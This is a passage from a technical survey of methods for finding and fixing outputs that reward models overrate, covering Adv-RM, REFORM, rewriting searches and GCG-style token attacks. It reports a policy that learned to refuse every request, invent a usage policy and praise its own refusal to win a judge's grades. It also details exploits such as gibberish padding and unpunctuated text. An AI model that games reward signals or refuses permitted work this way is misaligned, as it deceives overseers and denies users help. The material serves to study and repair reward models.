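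Most of the patterns worked across prompts. On a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the target gave 43.75 to repeated fragments such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. The shuffled-vocabulary attack on the Qwen target failed on 57 of 800 responses, and 48 of those failures came from six prompts on which all eight attempts failed.

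Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting responses from the different-vocabularies attack on the Llama target at intervals of 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and at every length up to 1,792 tokens, the mean score was no higher than that of the GPT-5 answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean jumped from about +7 to above +30. With a limit of 1,792 tokens, the search would have missed this exploit, though it might have found another. The test doesn't fully separate length from content, because cutting a response also removes its ending.

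### How a run can mislead

Many successful outputs can all use the same exploit. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the policy tends to settle on one pattern and repeat it. When all the responses in a group earn the same score, GRPO has nothing to learn from them, and further steps produce more copies. An attacker should count distinct patterns instead of outputs, and repeat the search with different random seeds, prompts or mappings. Zhang and colleagues found different patterns when they changed the mapping.

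A run with a strong KL penalty or an early stop may fail to find overrated outputs. Much of the gain in score may be real, with the policy writing good answers that have small quirks, such as needless length. These answers may be no worse than the ones they outscore, so they are not necessarily overrated. This is one reason later work treats plain over-optimization as a weak baseline attack.

The independent measure can also fail. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that reasoned before grading. Grades from the large judge, which served as the independent measure, rose as well, so the run looked like a success. The team then read more than 100 outputs and found that the model refused each request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that the rules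 prohibited writing text. The team rewrote the large judge's instructions to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared the answers, the same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative writing prompts.

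## Training an attacker on disagreement between reward models

The searches described so far used an independent measure of quality only to monitor the run. Bukharin and colleagues made a second reward model part of the attacker's reward. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that score above average on the target reward model and very low on the other. To repair the reward model, the team then added these responses to the training data for a new one and attacked that one too.

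### Disagreement in place of labels

A search for disagreement needs no correct answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) showed this in *Controversial stimuli* with models that recognize handwritten digits. They adjusted an image of random noise until one model classified it as a 7 and not a 3, while another classified it as a 3 and not a 7. At least one of the models had to be wrong, whatever the image showed. Thirty people then judged 720 such images. When both models were standard classifiers, the images were often meaningless to people, which counted against both models.

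*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applied the same idea to sentences. It searched for pairs of sentences where two language models strongly disagreed about which was more likely, then had people judge the pairs. *DeepXplore* (2017) used disagreement between similar neural networks to generate test inputs, then retrained a network on them. This gave up to 3% higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

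Reward models return scores instead of labels, so identifying a contradiction between them requires a reference point. If one reward model gives a response 4 and another gives it 1, both may still rate it better than usual and differ only on how much better. They contradict each other only if one score is above the reference point and the other is below it. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and used the starting policy's average score on each prompt as the target's reference point.

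### The attacker's reward

Write R₁ for the target, R₂ for the second reward model and T(x) for the starting policy's average score on prompt x according to the target. The attacker tries to

maximize the average of R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The weight λ is greater than 1, and the team tried 8, 10 and 12. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for every response, so the constraint becomes a penalty:

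- if R₁(x, y) > T(x), the reward is R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y)
- otherwise, the reward is R₁(x, y) − C

To illustrate what the weight does, suppose that T is 0, λ is 10, and there are two responses. One is a good answer to the prompt, and the other just repeats the question.

| | Good answer | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| Target score, R₁ | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Second reward model's score, R₂ | 1.0 | −2.0 |
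| Plain gap between the scores | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Attacker's reward, R₁ − 10·R₂ | −6.0 | 20.8 |

Rewarding an attacker for the plain gap would give the good answer a higher reward than the repeated question, even though both reward models score the good answer above average. With the weighted gap, the repeated question earns a much higher reward.

The constant C is meant to make every response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. Bukharin and colleagues print its value as −25, but their formula subtracts C, so they must have intended to deduct 25. If the repeated question had scored −0.1 on the target, it would have earned −25.1 instead of 19.9. The ordering can still fail when the second reward model scores an answer very highly. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and 3 on the second reward model earns −29, which is less than it would earn by narrowly missing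 the threshold. This does little harm because it only steers the attacker away from answers that are probably excellent.

Above the threshold, lowering the second score by one point adds ten times as much to the attacker's reward as raising the target's score by one point. Training therefore pushes the attacker strongly to exceed the starting policy's average score on the target, but only weakly to go far beyond it. The repeated question in the example would score above an average response but below the good answer, so best-of-n sampling would never return it if the pool contained a good answer. Adv-RM searches for bad responses that the target overrates, which are not necessarily the ones it scores highest.

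The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with RLOO, a relative of GRPO. It writes four responses to each prompt, and the optimizer compares each response's reward with the average for the other three. The team collected responses from throughout training and kept those that scored above T(x) on the target and had a weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the starting policy's responses.

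To apply this filter to the example, suppose that both reward models' scores for ordinary responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the weighted difference is then

1 + 10² − 2 · 10 · 0.8 = 85

and its standard deviation is 9.2. The repeated question has a z-score of 20.8/9.2 = 2.26 and passes. The good answer has a z-score of −0.65 and fails. With such a large λ, the filter mostly tests whether the second reward model's score is unusually low. About 2.5% of ordinary responses would also exceed 1.96 if the differences were normally distributed, but with scores this closely correlated, very few of those would also beat the average on the target.

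### When disagreement indicates low quality

The method assumes that a large disagreement is a sign of a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a gold reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained two reward models on its labels, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and measured how the disagreement between them correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on samples from the trained attacker. In a linear fit, disagreement would therefore account for 0.25% of the variance in gold score on the ordinary samples and 49% on the attack samples. The target's own scores were similar in both sets, so they did not reveal the difference.

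The paper uses one symbol for both the plain gap and the weighted difference. The −0.05 presumably refers to the plain gap, because with λ near 10 the weighted difference is close to the second reward model's score with its sign reversed. A competent reward model's score should correlate positively with quality on ordinary samples, so the weighted difference should correlate negatively.

The contrast probably arises because ordinary responses resemble the training data, where both reward models have learned to give nearly the same scores. The small gaps that remain come mostly from the random seed and carry no information about quality. Large gaps occur on text unlike the training data, where training has not forced the scores to agree. When a model that normally writes competent answers moves that far from its usual output, the result is usually worse, though an unfamiliar response could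 also be unusually good.

Earlier work on ordinary text found disagreement less useful than hoped. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained groups of reward models on comparisons between summaries. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. When they used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labeling, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They suspected that the reward models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. They also noted that they had chosen only among existing summaries, and that newly written pairs might be more informative. Adv-RM generates new responses for this purpose.

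When training a policy, some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement between reward models from the reward. If disagreement is almost unrelated to the quality of typical responses, as the weak correlation on ordinary samples suggests, much of that penalty is noise.

### The controlled experiment

For the controlled attack, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward served as the gold model and relabeled a public set of preference data. The target and the second reward model each had 8 billion parameters and again differed only in their random seed. The team compared Adv-RM with four other ways of producing overrated outputs:

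- *over-optimization* trained an ordinary policy against the target for 150 steps, three times as long as gave the best policy
- *word substitution* replaced words with synonyms and kept the variants that most raised the target's score
- *style rewriting* put responses into styles such as Shakespearean English or satire
- *swapped responses* answered a prompt with a response written for a different one

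As before, the standard criterion requires a misordered pair, and the strict criterion requires an above-average target score and a very low gold score.

| Attack | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Word substitution | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Style rewriting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
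| Swapped responses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Adv-RM had four attempts per prompt and kept the one with the largest weighted difference. The paper gives a standard error of zero for its 100% results because the formula always gives zero at 100%. With 128 successes on 128 prompts, a true failure rate of about 2% is still plausible.

Synonyms and style changes barely affect an answer's quality, so they usually gave little basis for strong disagreement between the two reward models. Over-optimization mostly produced good responses with quirks such as excessive formatting. This over-optimization was also fairly mild, since some exploits appear much later in training. An attack can succeed without a second reward model, as the gibberish found by Zhang and colleagues shows, but adding one rewards the attacker for making its responses bad.

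Bukharin and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, measuring success on the strict criterion. Without the filter, the rate fell from 92.9% to 73.3%. It was 16.4% without unequal weights and zero without the threshold, though the paper does not state whether these removals were cumulative. The rate fell to zero because, without a threshold, the attacker can earn a high reward by writing text that both reward models score very low, and such text is bad but not overrated. With equal weights, good answers can qualify if the target model scores them higher than the second model does.

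### Three large reward models

The team then attacked three public reward models: Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model that had served as the gold model, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. All three were near the top of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Skywork reported that its two reward models ranked first and third in September 2024. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reported a score of 94.1 for the 70B reward model, the best of more than 140 on October 1, 2024, and *HelpSteer 2* reported 92.0% for a reward model built on Nemotron-4-340B.

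The 70B model was the second reward model in the attacks on the Skywork and 340B models. For the attack on the 70B model itself, the team used its own unreleased reward model.

No gold model was available for these targets, so human raters and two LLM judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, assessed whether the response that the target scored higher was actually worse. The human raters compared about 50 pairs per method and could mark a pair as similar in quality. The LLM judges compared pairs for 128 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders, and a judge's preference counted only if it was the same both times.

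| Target | Attack | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Word substitution | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Over-optimization | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Word substitution | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Over-optimization | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Word substitution | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Over-optimization | 18% | 23% | 19% |
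| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By the human ratings, Adv-RM succeeded at least three times as often as either alternative on every target. The difference between 83% and 79% means little, because each figure has a standard error of more than 5 points.

The three attacks found different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. People can easily recognize all of these, and a developer could write a simple test for two of them. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one successful pattern, so the runs don't show that each reward model has only one weakness, or that the Skywork model would penalize missing punctuation.

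The judges were much less reliable than these flaws would suggest. Adv-RM's attacks on the 70B model succeeded 24% of the time according to Llama 405B's verdicts, but 83% of the time according to the human raters. Llama 405B agreed closely with the human raters on the other two targets, so it was not too lenient in general. It may have missed gibberish buried in long text, and it may share that weakness with the 70B reward model, which is also built on a Llama model. The rule about order could also have lowered the judge's figure, because if a judge chooses whichever response comes first, its two verdicts conflict and the attack counts as a failure.

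Judges can also overestimate an attack's success. Word substitution succeeded against the Skywork model 56% of the time as judged by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 20% as judged by the human raters and 2% as judged by Llama 405B. A response with a few replaced words is often about as good as the original, and the human raters could mark the two as about equal. Bukharin and colleagues' table shows errors in both directions, but they warn only that judges may underestimate Adv-RM's success because the attacks may fool the judges too.

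The results also make the controlled experiment harder to interpret, because it used the 70B model's scores as the measure of true quality. The attacker in that experiment was not trained to raise those scores, so the 70B model's tendency to overrate buried gibberish had less chance to matter. Still, the 100% success rate measures agreement with a reward model that Adv-RM later fooled, so the human ratings are stronger evidence that the method finds bad outputs.

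When the team tried the attacks on other reward models, it found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The attack on the 340B model failed against the 70B model partly because of the method, which rewarded that attack for outputs the 70B model scored low. The attack on the 70B model used a different second reward model, so its failure against the 340B model is more informative.

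### Retraining without new labels

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues turned each successful attack into a training pair, with the attack response as the rejected one. The preferred response was an answer from the starting policy that scored above that policy's average on the target reward model, but below the attack response. The target therefore ranks every new pair wrongly, and each pair produces a large loss. The team added around 1,000 pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch.

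No person has to label these pairs, but their labels depend on two assumptions. One is that a low score from the second reward model means a bad response. Because that score has so much weight, the attacker can also succeed by finding a good response that the second model underrates. In the attacks on the 70B and 340B models, human raters did not confirm the labels of about a fifth of the pairs. Those pairs could include underrated good responses as well as near-ties. In the controlled experiment, such underrating was much rarer, as measured by the gold model.

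The other assumption is that the preferred response is good. The evidence is its above-average score from the target, the same reward model whose errors the attack has just exposed. If the target overrates long answers, for example, the preferred responses will tend to be long, and retraining could strengthen that bias. The controlled experiment showed little sign of this, since policies trained with the new reward model did not become much more verbose. The assumption is also safer when the preferred response is compared with gibberish, because even a mediocre answer is better than gibberish.

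In the controlled setting, about 1,000 pairs gave the best final policy, and larger numbers made it worse. The team attributes this to overfitting, because the attacks were not very diverse. For example, a reward model trained on thousands of unpunctuated responses, all marked as rejected, can reduce its loss by giving more and more weight to punctuation, and lose some of what it learned from the original comparisons.

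After the first retraining, the team trained a new attacker against the new reward model, added the outputs it found to the data and retrained again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds improved the policy little. These experiments used reward models with 8 billion parameters. The team did not retrain the three large public reward models, so the study does not show whether the same number of pairs and rounds would fix them.

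The main benefit was that policy training stayed useful for longer. With human preference data, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving over the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. In the controlled setting, peak quality rose only slightly, but the decline afterwards was much smaller. The smaller decline matters because developers cannot see true quality during training and may not stop at the peak.

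The team also compared Adv-RM with averaging several reward models, subtracting a penalty for their disagreement, and RRM, which adds training pairs containing responses to unrelated prompts. RRM also performed well, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. The two methods can be combined. In the experiments with human preference data, the team measured policy quality with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70B reward model. All three had judged some of the attacks differently from people, so they could miss a policy that had learned to hide gibberish in long answers.

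The repair raised the reward model's overall RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0. Its score rose from 61.2 to 64.0 on the difficult chat comparisons and fell from 97.2 to 96.1 on the easier ones. A developer choosing between the two reward models by this benchmark would have had almost no reason to prefer the repaired one, even though it supported at least twice as many useful training steps.

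Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. The paper reports that conventional training uses 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each of the two Adv-RM rounds added another 224, with 192 for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model. These figures add up to the full 672, so the total excludes training the second reward model and trying several values of λ. A developer starting from scratch would need more GPU-hours.

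### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models overrate, because its reward pushes the attacker away from such responses. If a flattering but false answer scores 3 on both reward models, with λ = 10 it earns 3 − 30 = −27, far less than the repeated question earned. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss these errors. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, blame shared biases in the training data for Adv-RM's weaker results in their own comparison. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the reward models.

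The overlap was considerable in these experiments. In the controlled setting, the two reward models started from the same model and were trained on the same data. Among the public targets, Skywork was trained partly on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses also used to train both Nemotron reward models. If the people who rated HelpSteer2 favored some superficial feature, all three reward models could have learned to favor it, and the attacker would not have been rewarded for exposing it.

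A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing a second reward model that was built from a different pretrained model and trained on different data. *Helping or Herding* (2023) found that groups of reward models pretrained separately generalized better than groups that differed only in later training, but that even the separately pretrained models shared some errors.

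## Generating failures by steered decoding and by rewriting

An attacker can find overrated outputs by steered decoding or by rewriting, neither of which needs reinforcement learning or a second reward model. Steered decoding uses the target reward model's scores to choose each token as a language model writes an answer. Rewriting starts from a finished answer, changes one feature of it and checks whether the score moves the wrong way.

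### Choosing each token by the target's score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, built a steered decoding method called REFORM. It needs a model that writes bad answers. To get one, the developer swaps the labels in a set of human preferences, so that the rejected response in each pair counts as the preferred one, and trains a policy on the result. The target's scores then steer this "flipped" policy toward bad answers that score well. For each position in the response, the software does the following:

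1. It keeps the k tokens that the flipped policy considers most likely to come next. Pathmanathan and Huang used k = 5.
2. It adds each of these tokens to the response so far and gets the target's score for all five partial responses.
3. It picks the token with the highest value of r + α · log π⁻, where r is the target's score, π⁻ is the flipped policy's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts.

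Suppose a user asks how to get out of paying a restaurant bill, and the response so far is "The best way is to". With invented numbers and α = 1, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Target's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.3 | −0.62 |
| leave | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.6 | −0.79 |
| quietly | 0.15 | −1.90 | 1.8 | −0.10 |
| simply | 0.08 | −2.53 | 1.9 | −0.63 |
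| leverage | 0.04 | −3.22 | 2.6 | −0.62 |

The software picks "quietly". With α = 0 it would pick "leverage", which has the highest score, and with α = 5 it would pick "run", which the policy was most likely to write on its own.

Reward models are trained on complete responses, so the score of a partial response is only a rough guide to its final score. Ideally, the search would use the average score over every possible completion, but that would take far too much computation. Because the search looks only one token ahead, it can also miss a trick that raises the score only several words later.

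The method can also be reversed to find good answers that score too low. A policy trained on the original preferences proposes the tokens, and the search favors those with low scores. The printed objective appears to contain an error. It minimizes r + α · log π, but the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimizing the sum favors unlikely tokens. If two tokens both score 1.0 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the totals with α = 1 are 0.31 and −3.61, so the rare token is chosen. Pathmanathan and Huang write that the extra term should keep the text coherent, which requires minimizing r − α · log π instead. Their published code supports this reading. It reverses the sign of the target's scores, converts them to probabilities, adds the policy's token probabilities and samples from the result, which favors likely tokens.

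### What REFORM found

The experiments used two sets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (42,537 training pairs) and BeaverTails (about 75,000). The main reward models, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ordered only 63% and 69% of test pairs correctly, so about a third of ordinary pairs already contained an overrated response in the loose sense.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with edits by a large language model, which made either random changes or changes to a named attribute such as clarity. Each method had one attempt per response. An attempt succeeded if the new version reversed the target reward model's ranking against the other response in the original pair. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether harmful answers were still harmful and harmless ones still harmless.

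REFORM was clearly better at finding good answers that scored too low, which both kinds of edit mostly failed to find. The edits also found bad answers that scored too high, and REFORM had no clear advantage there. Raising k to 10 or more found more of these overrated answers but made them less readable. REFORM's main advantage is therefore finding the errors that policy training is less likely to exploit.

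One of the answers REFORM found responded to a request for ways to steal personal data. It scored 6.03, compared with 3.38 for the answer marked as preferred, although it was full of misspellings and listed Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, as security software. The preferred answer also explained how to steal the data, so REFORM's answer was worse mainly in its writing. REFORM labels an answer "bad" based on which policy wrote it, and here that label is weak evidence of which answer is more harmful.

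For retraining, the team selected the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, meaning those the reward model ordered most confidently. They considered these pairs the most influential, based on earlier work. They generated a good and a bad variant for each pair and planned to keep only the variants that the target misranked. They paired each misranked bad variant, as the rejected response, with the original good answer, and each misranked good variant, as the preferred response, with the original bad answer. The Helpful-Harmless data grew by 10% to 46,790 pairs. This increase is almost exactly two variants per selected pair, so either nearly every variant passed the filter or the published total does not account for the filter.

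Training a new reward model from scratch on the larger dataset lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Fine-tuning the old reward model on the new pairs alone cut its BeaverTails accuracy to 51.5%, about as good as guessing.

To test robustness, the team had Llama-3-70B alter test answers by padding them or by misspelling, repeating or capitalizing harmful words, then measured how much less often the preferred answer won. REFORM reduced this loss on average and beat RRM, which needed eight times the original data, though it did slightly worse on capitals. In the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) put the average improvement at 35% to 45%. However, the formula for this measure alters only the preferred answer, so it tests for good answers that score too low. The evidence on overrating is indirect. Gemini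 judged policies optimized against the repaired reward model to be about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

The attribute edits in that comparison came from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). The method takes two responses and a list of 15 attributes. For each attribute, a language model picks out the relevant words, then uses them to rewrite either the lower-scoring response to be better than the other or the higher-scoring one to be worse. The attacker needs only the reward model's scores.

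These edits are meant to change quality, so a reversed ranking is often correct. If a rewrite makes an answer less accurate and its score falls below the other answer's, the reward model is working as intended. An edit reveals overrating only when it makes the answer worse and the score rises.

A rewriter may also change more than the attacker asked for, such as fixing the grammar while removing a compliment. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose an answer with a compliment scores 2.0, a rewrite without it scores 2.5, and a second rewrite that puts it back scores 3.1. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests the compliment lowers the score by 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites, which have both been through the rewriter, suggests it raises the score by 0.6.

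### Fixed transformations

Applying the same prepared changes to every reward model takes less compute. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench. Some add quotation marks, typos or spaces around punctuation, some paraphrase the text, and others target code, mathematics or safety. Most change both responses in the same way, so any loss of style affects both and the ranking should stay the same. A few are more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

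All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appeared in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always followed the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so part of that reward model's benchmark score had depended on the box. Of the seven reward models that output scores, the one that was originally the most accurate no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

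Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with human rating s and paraphrase ỹ, the loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. This also helped with changes that were not paraphrases. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, the transformations had reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 points, and they reduced the new one's by 8.7. But more than half of that improvement came from a lower starting point: accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On the safety pairs, accuracy fell on both. The better evidence comes from using the reward model to select answers. In best-of-64 sampling and in training on the selected answers, a judge preferred the new reward model's results to the ordinary one's in up to 59% of comparisons.

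Prepared changes can find only the weaknesses that someone thought to include, and a reasonable guess about the direction of a bias may be wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher, as many people would expect, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below a shorter wrong answer. Fein and colleagues suggest that training data meant to remove the old bias had overcorrected it. An attacker who only tried padding bad answers would have missed the newer models' bias against padding.

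### Letting a model propose the weakness

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model read several responses to a prompt, with their scores, and suggest features that the high-scoring ones share. A rewriter then produces versions of other responses with and without each feature. The software records how much the feature changes the reward model's score on average and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. It keeps the features that best combine a large score increase with a low rate of preference by the judge, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process.

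The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2. On questions about political opinions, one line of guesses developed as follows:

| Round | Feature | Change in target's score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

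The first two guesses were wrong, and this line of inquiry began only because one sampled response contained a typo. Few people would have thought to test triple spaces. The effect is modest, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a difference of 0.41 means a 60% chance of being preferred.

Invented facts had a much larger effect. On questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favored unsourced quotations attributed to officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem, so they wrote a more general description by hand to cover specific, false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, equivalent to a 93% chance of preferring the version with the added details, but the judge chose those versions only 16% of the time.

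Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 final candidates, and 10 of them replicated on new prompts. The final tests used rewriters from three companies to limit side effects. The results varied by topic. For example, the reward model scored lists higher in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of requests.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, went further and trained a model to make the guesses. It sees a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and describes behaviors that might explain the difference. A rewriter then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The team trained the model to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed. The table shows how often explanations passed both tests, using the best of three trained versions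 for each target:

| Target | Jiang and colleagues' attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% of explanations would pass by chance. Even the trained model's explanations passed less than half the time.

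A correct explanation of what a reward model favors does not necessarily reveal a weakness, because reward models should favor some behaviors, such as answering the question directly. From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues picked out six suspicious patterns, including padding, more formal wording and repeating the user's details. Another was adding precise-sounding uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence", to an estimate without any basis. Fein and colleagues had found that putting a plain "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer cut reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The two studies used different reward models, but the contrast suggests that "uncertainty" is too broad to test as a single attribute.

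The team then inserted the six patterns into rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward models on the results. FsfairX's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 74.8%. For all three targets, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the gain.

### Comparing the methods

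All of these methods need only scores from the target, but REFORM also needs token probabilities from its own policy and a target that can score unfinished text.

| Method | Main cost | Fluency | Dependence on prior guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | Training a flipped policy, then five scores per token | Readable on average, with many misspellings | Low, but needs labeled preferences |
| Attribute edits | Several language model calls per attribute and response | Usually fluent | High: a fixed list of attributes |
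| reWordBench | Preparing the changes once, then scoring | From natural paraphrases to coded text | High: a fixed list of changes |
| Wang and colleagues' search | Many calls to rewriters and a judge | Depends on the feature | Lower: a language model makes the guesses |
| RewardExplainer | Training a model on tested edits, then one pass per response pair | Usually fluent | Lower: learned from the target's scores |

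REFORM avoids the computation needed to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but generating a 512-token answer, the default limit in its code, still requires computing 2,560 scores. Someone must also work out what the failures it finds have in common, whereas the last two methods produce descriptions that a developer can test on new prompts and turn into training data.

These searches are unlikely to find the long gibberish that Zhang and colleagues obtained by reinforcement learning. That exploit needed far longer responses than REFORM's default limit allows, and neither an ordinary policy nor a rewriter starting from a normal answer would produce text like it.

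## Changing or adding single tokens to raise a score

The searches described so far generate or rewrite whole answers. An attacker can instead choose individual tokens, adding a few to an existing response or building a short one from scratch. This can find text that a language model would almost never write, but also one-word answers that a judge overrates.

### Why a gradient step does not land on a word

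With an image, one gradient is enough for an attack. The attacker computes g, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and changes the image x to

x + ε · sign(g)

An attack on an image can move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, and the result is still an image. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same step to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. But a vocabulary has a limited number of embeddings, and the changed values will almost never match one of them, so the result is almost never text that a policy could write.

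Take a toy scorer that reads responses of two tokens. Its vocabulary has five tokens with embeddings of two numbers each: "x" (0, 0), "good" (1, 0), "sure" (0, 1), "wow" (2, 1) and "code" (−1, 1). If the first token has the embedding (a₁, a₂) and the second (b₁, b₂), the score is

r = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₁² + b₁ + 2b₂ − b₁²

The response "x x" scores 0. The gradient for the first position is (2, 1), so a step with ε = 0.4 moves that position's embedding to (0.4, 0.4) and raises the score to 1.04. The nearest real token is still "x", so rounding to it returns the score to 0.

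### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Researchers introduced it in 2023 to find suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Applied to a reward model, each step works as follows:

1. The software computes the gradient gᵢ of the score with respect to the embedding at each position i that the attacker may change.
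2. For every position and every token v in the vocabulary, it estimates the gain from a swap as (e_v − eᵢ) · gᵢ, where e_v is the embedding of the new token and eᵢ that of the current one.
3. It shortlists swaps with large estimates and gets the target's exact score for each resulting string.
4. It keeps the string with the highest exact score and starts again from there.

For the response "x x", the gradients are (2, 1) in position 1 and (1, 2) in position 2, which gives these gains:

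| New token | Position 1, estimated | Position 1, exact | Position 2, estimated | Position 2, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| wow | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| code | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

With a shortlist of two tokens per position, the attacker scores "wow" and "good" in position 1, and "wow" and "sure" in position 2. The gradient estimate was highest for "wow" in position 1, but the exact gain is only 1. The estimate was too high because it treats the scorer as linear and "wow" is far from "x". The largest exact gain comes from "sure" in position 2, so the response becomes "x sure" and scores 2.

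The shortlist saves little compute here, but with ten positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 1.28 million possible swaps. One gradient computation estimates how much each swap would change the score.

An attacker can find the single-token response with the highest score by scoring every token in the vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. One model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE" and ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the top. Some models also scored good answers too low, ranking ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, beside slurs and fragments of code.

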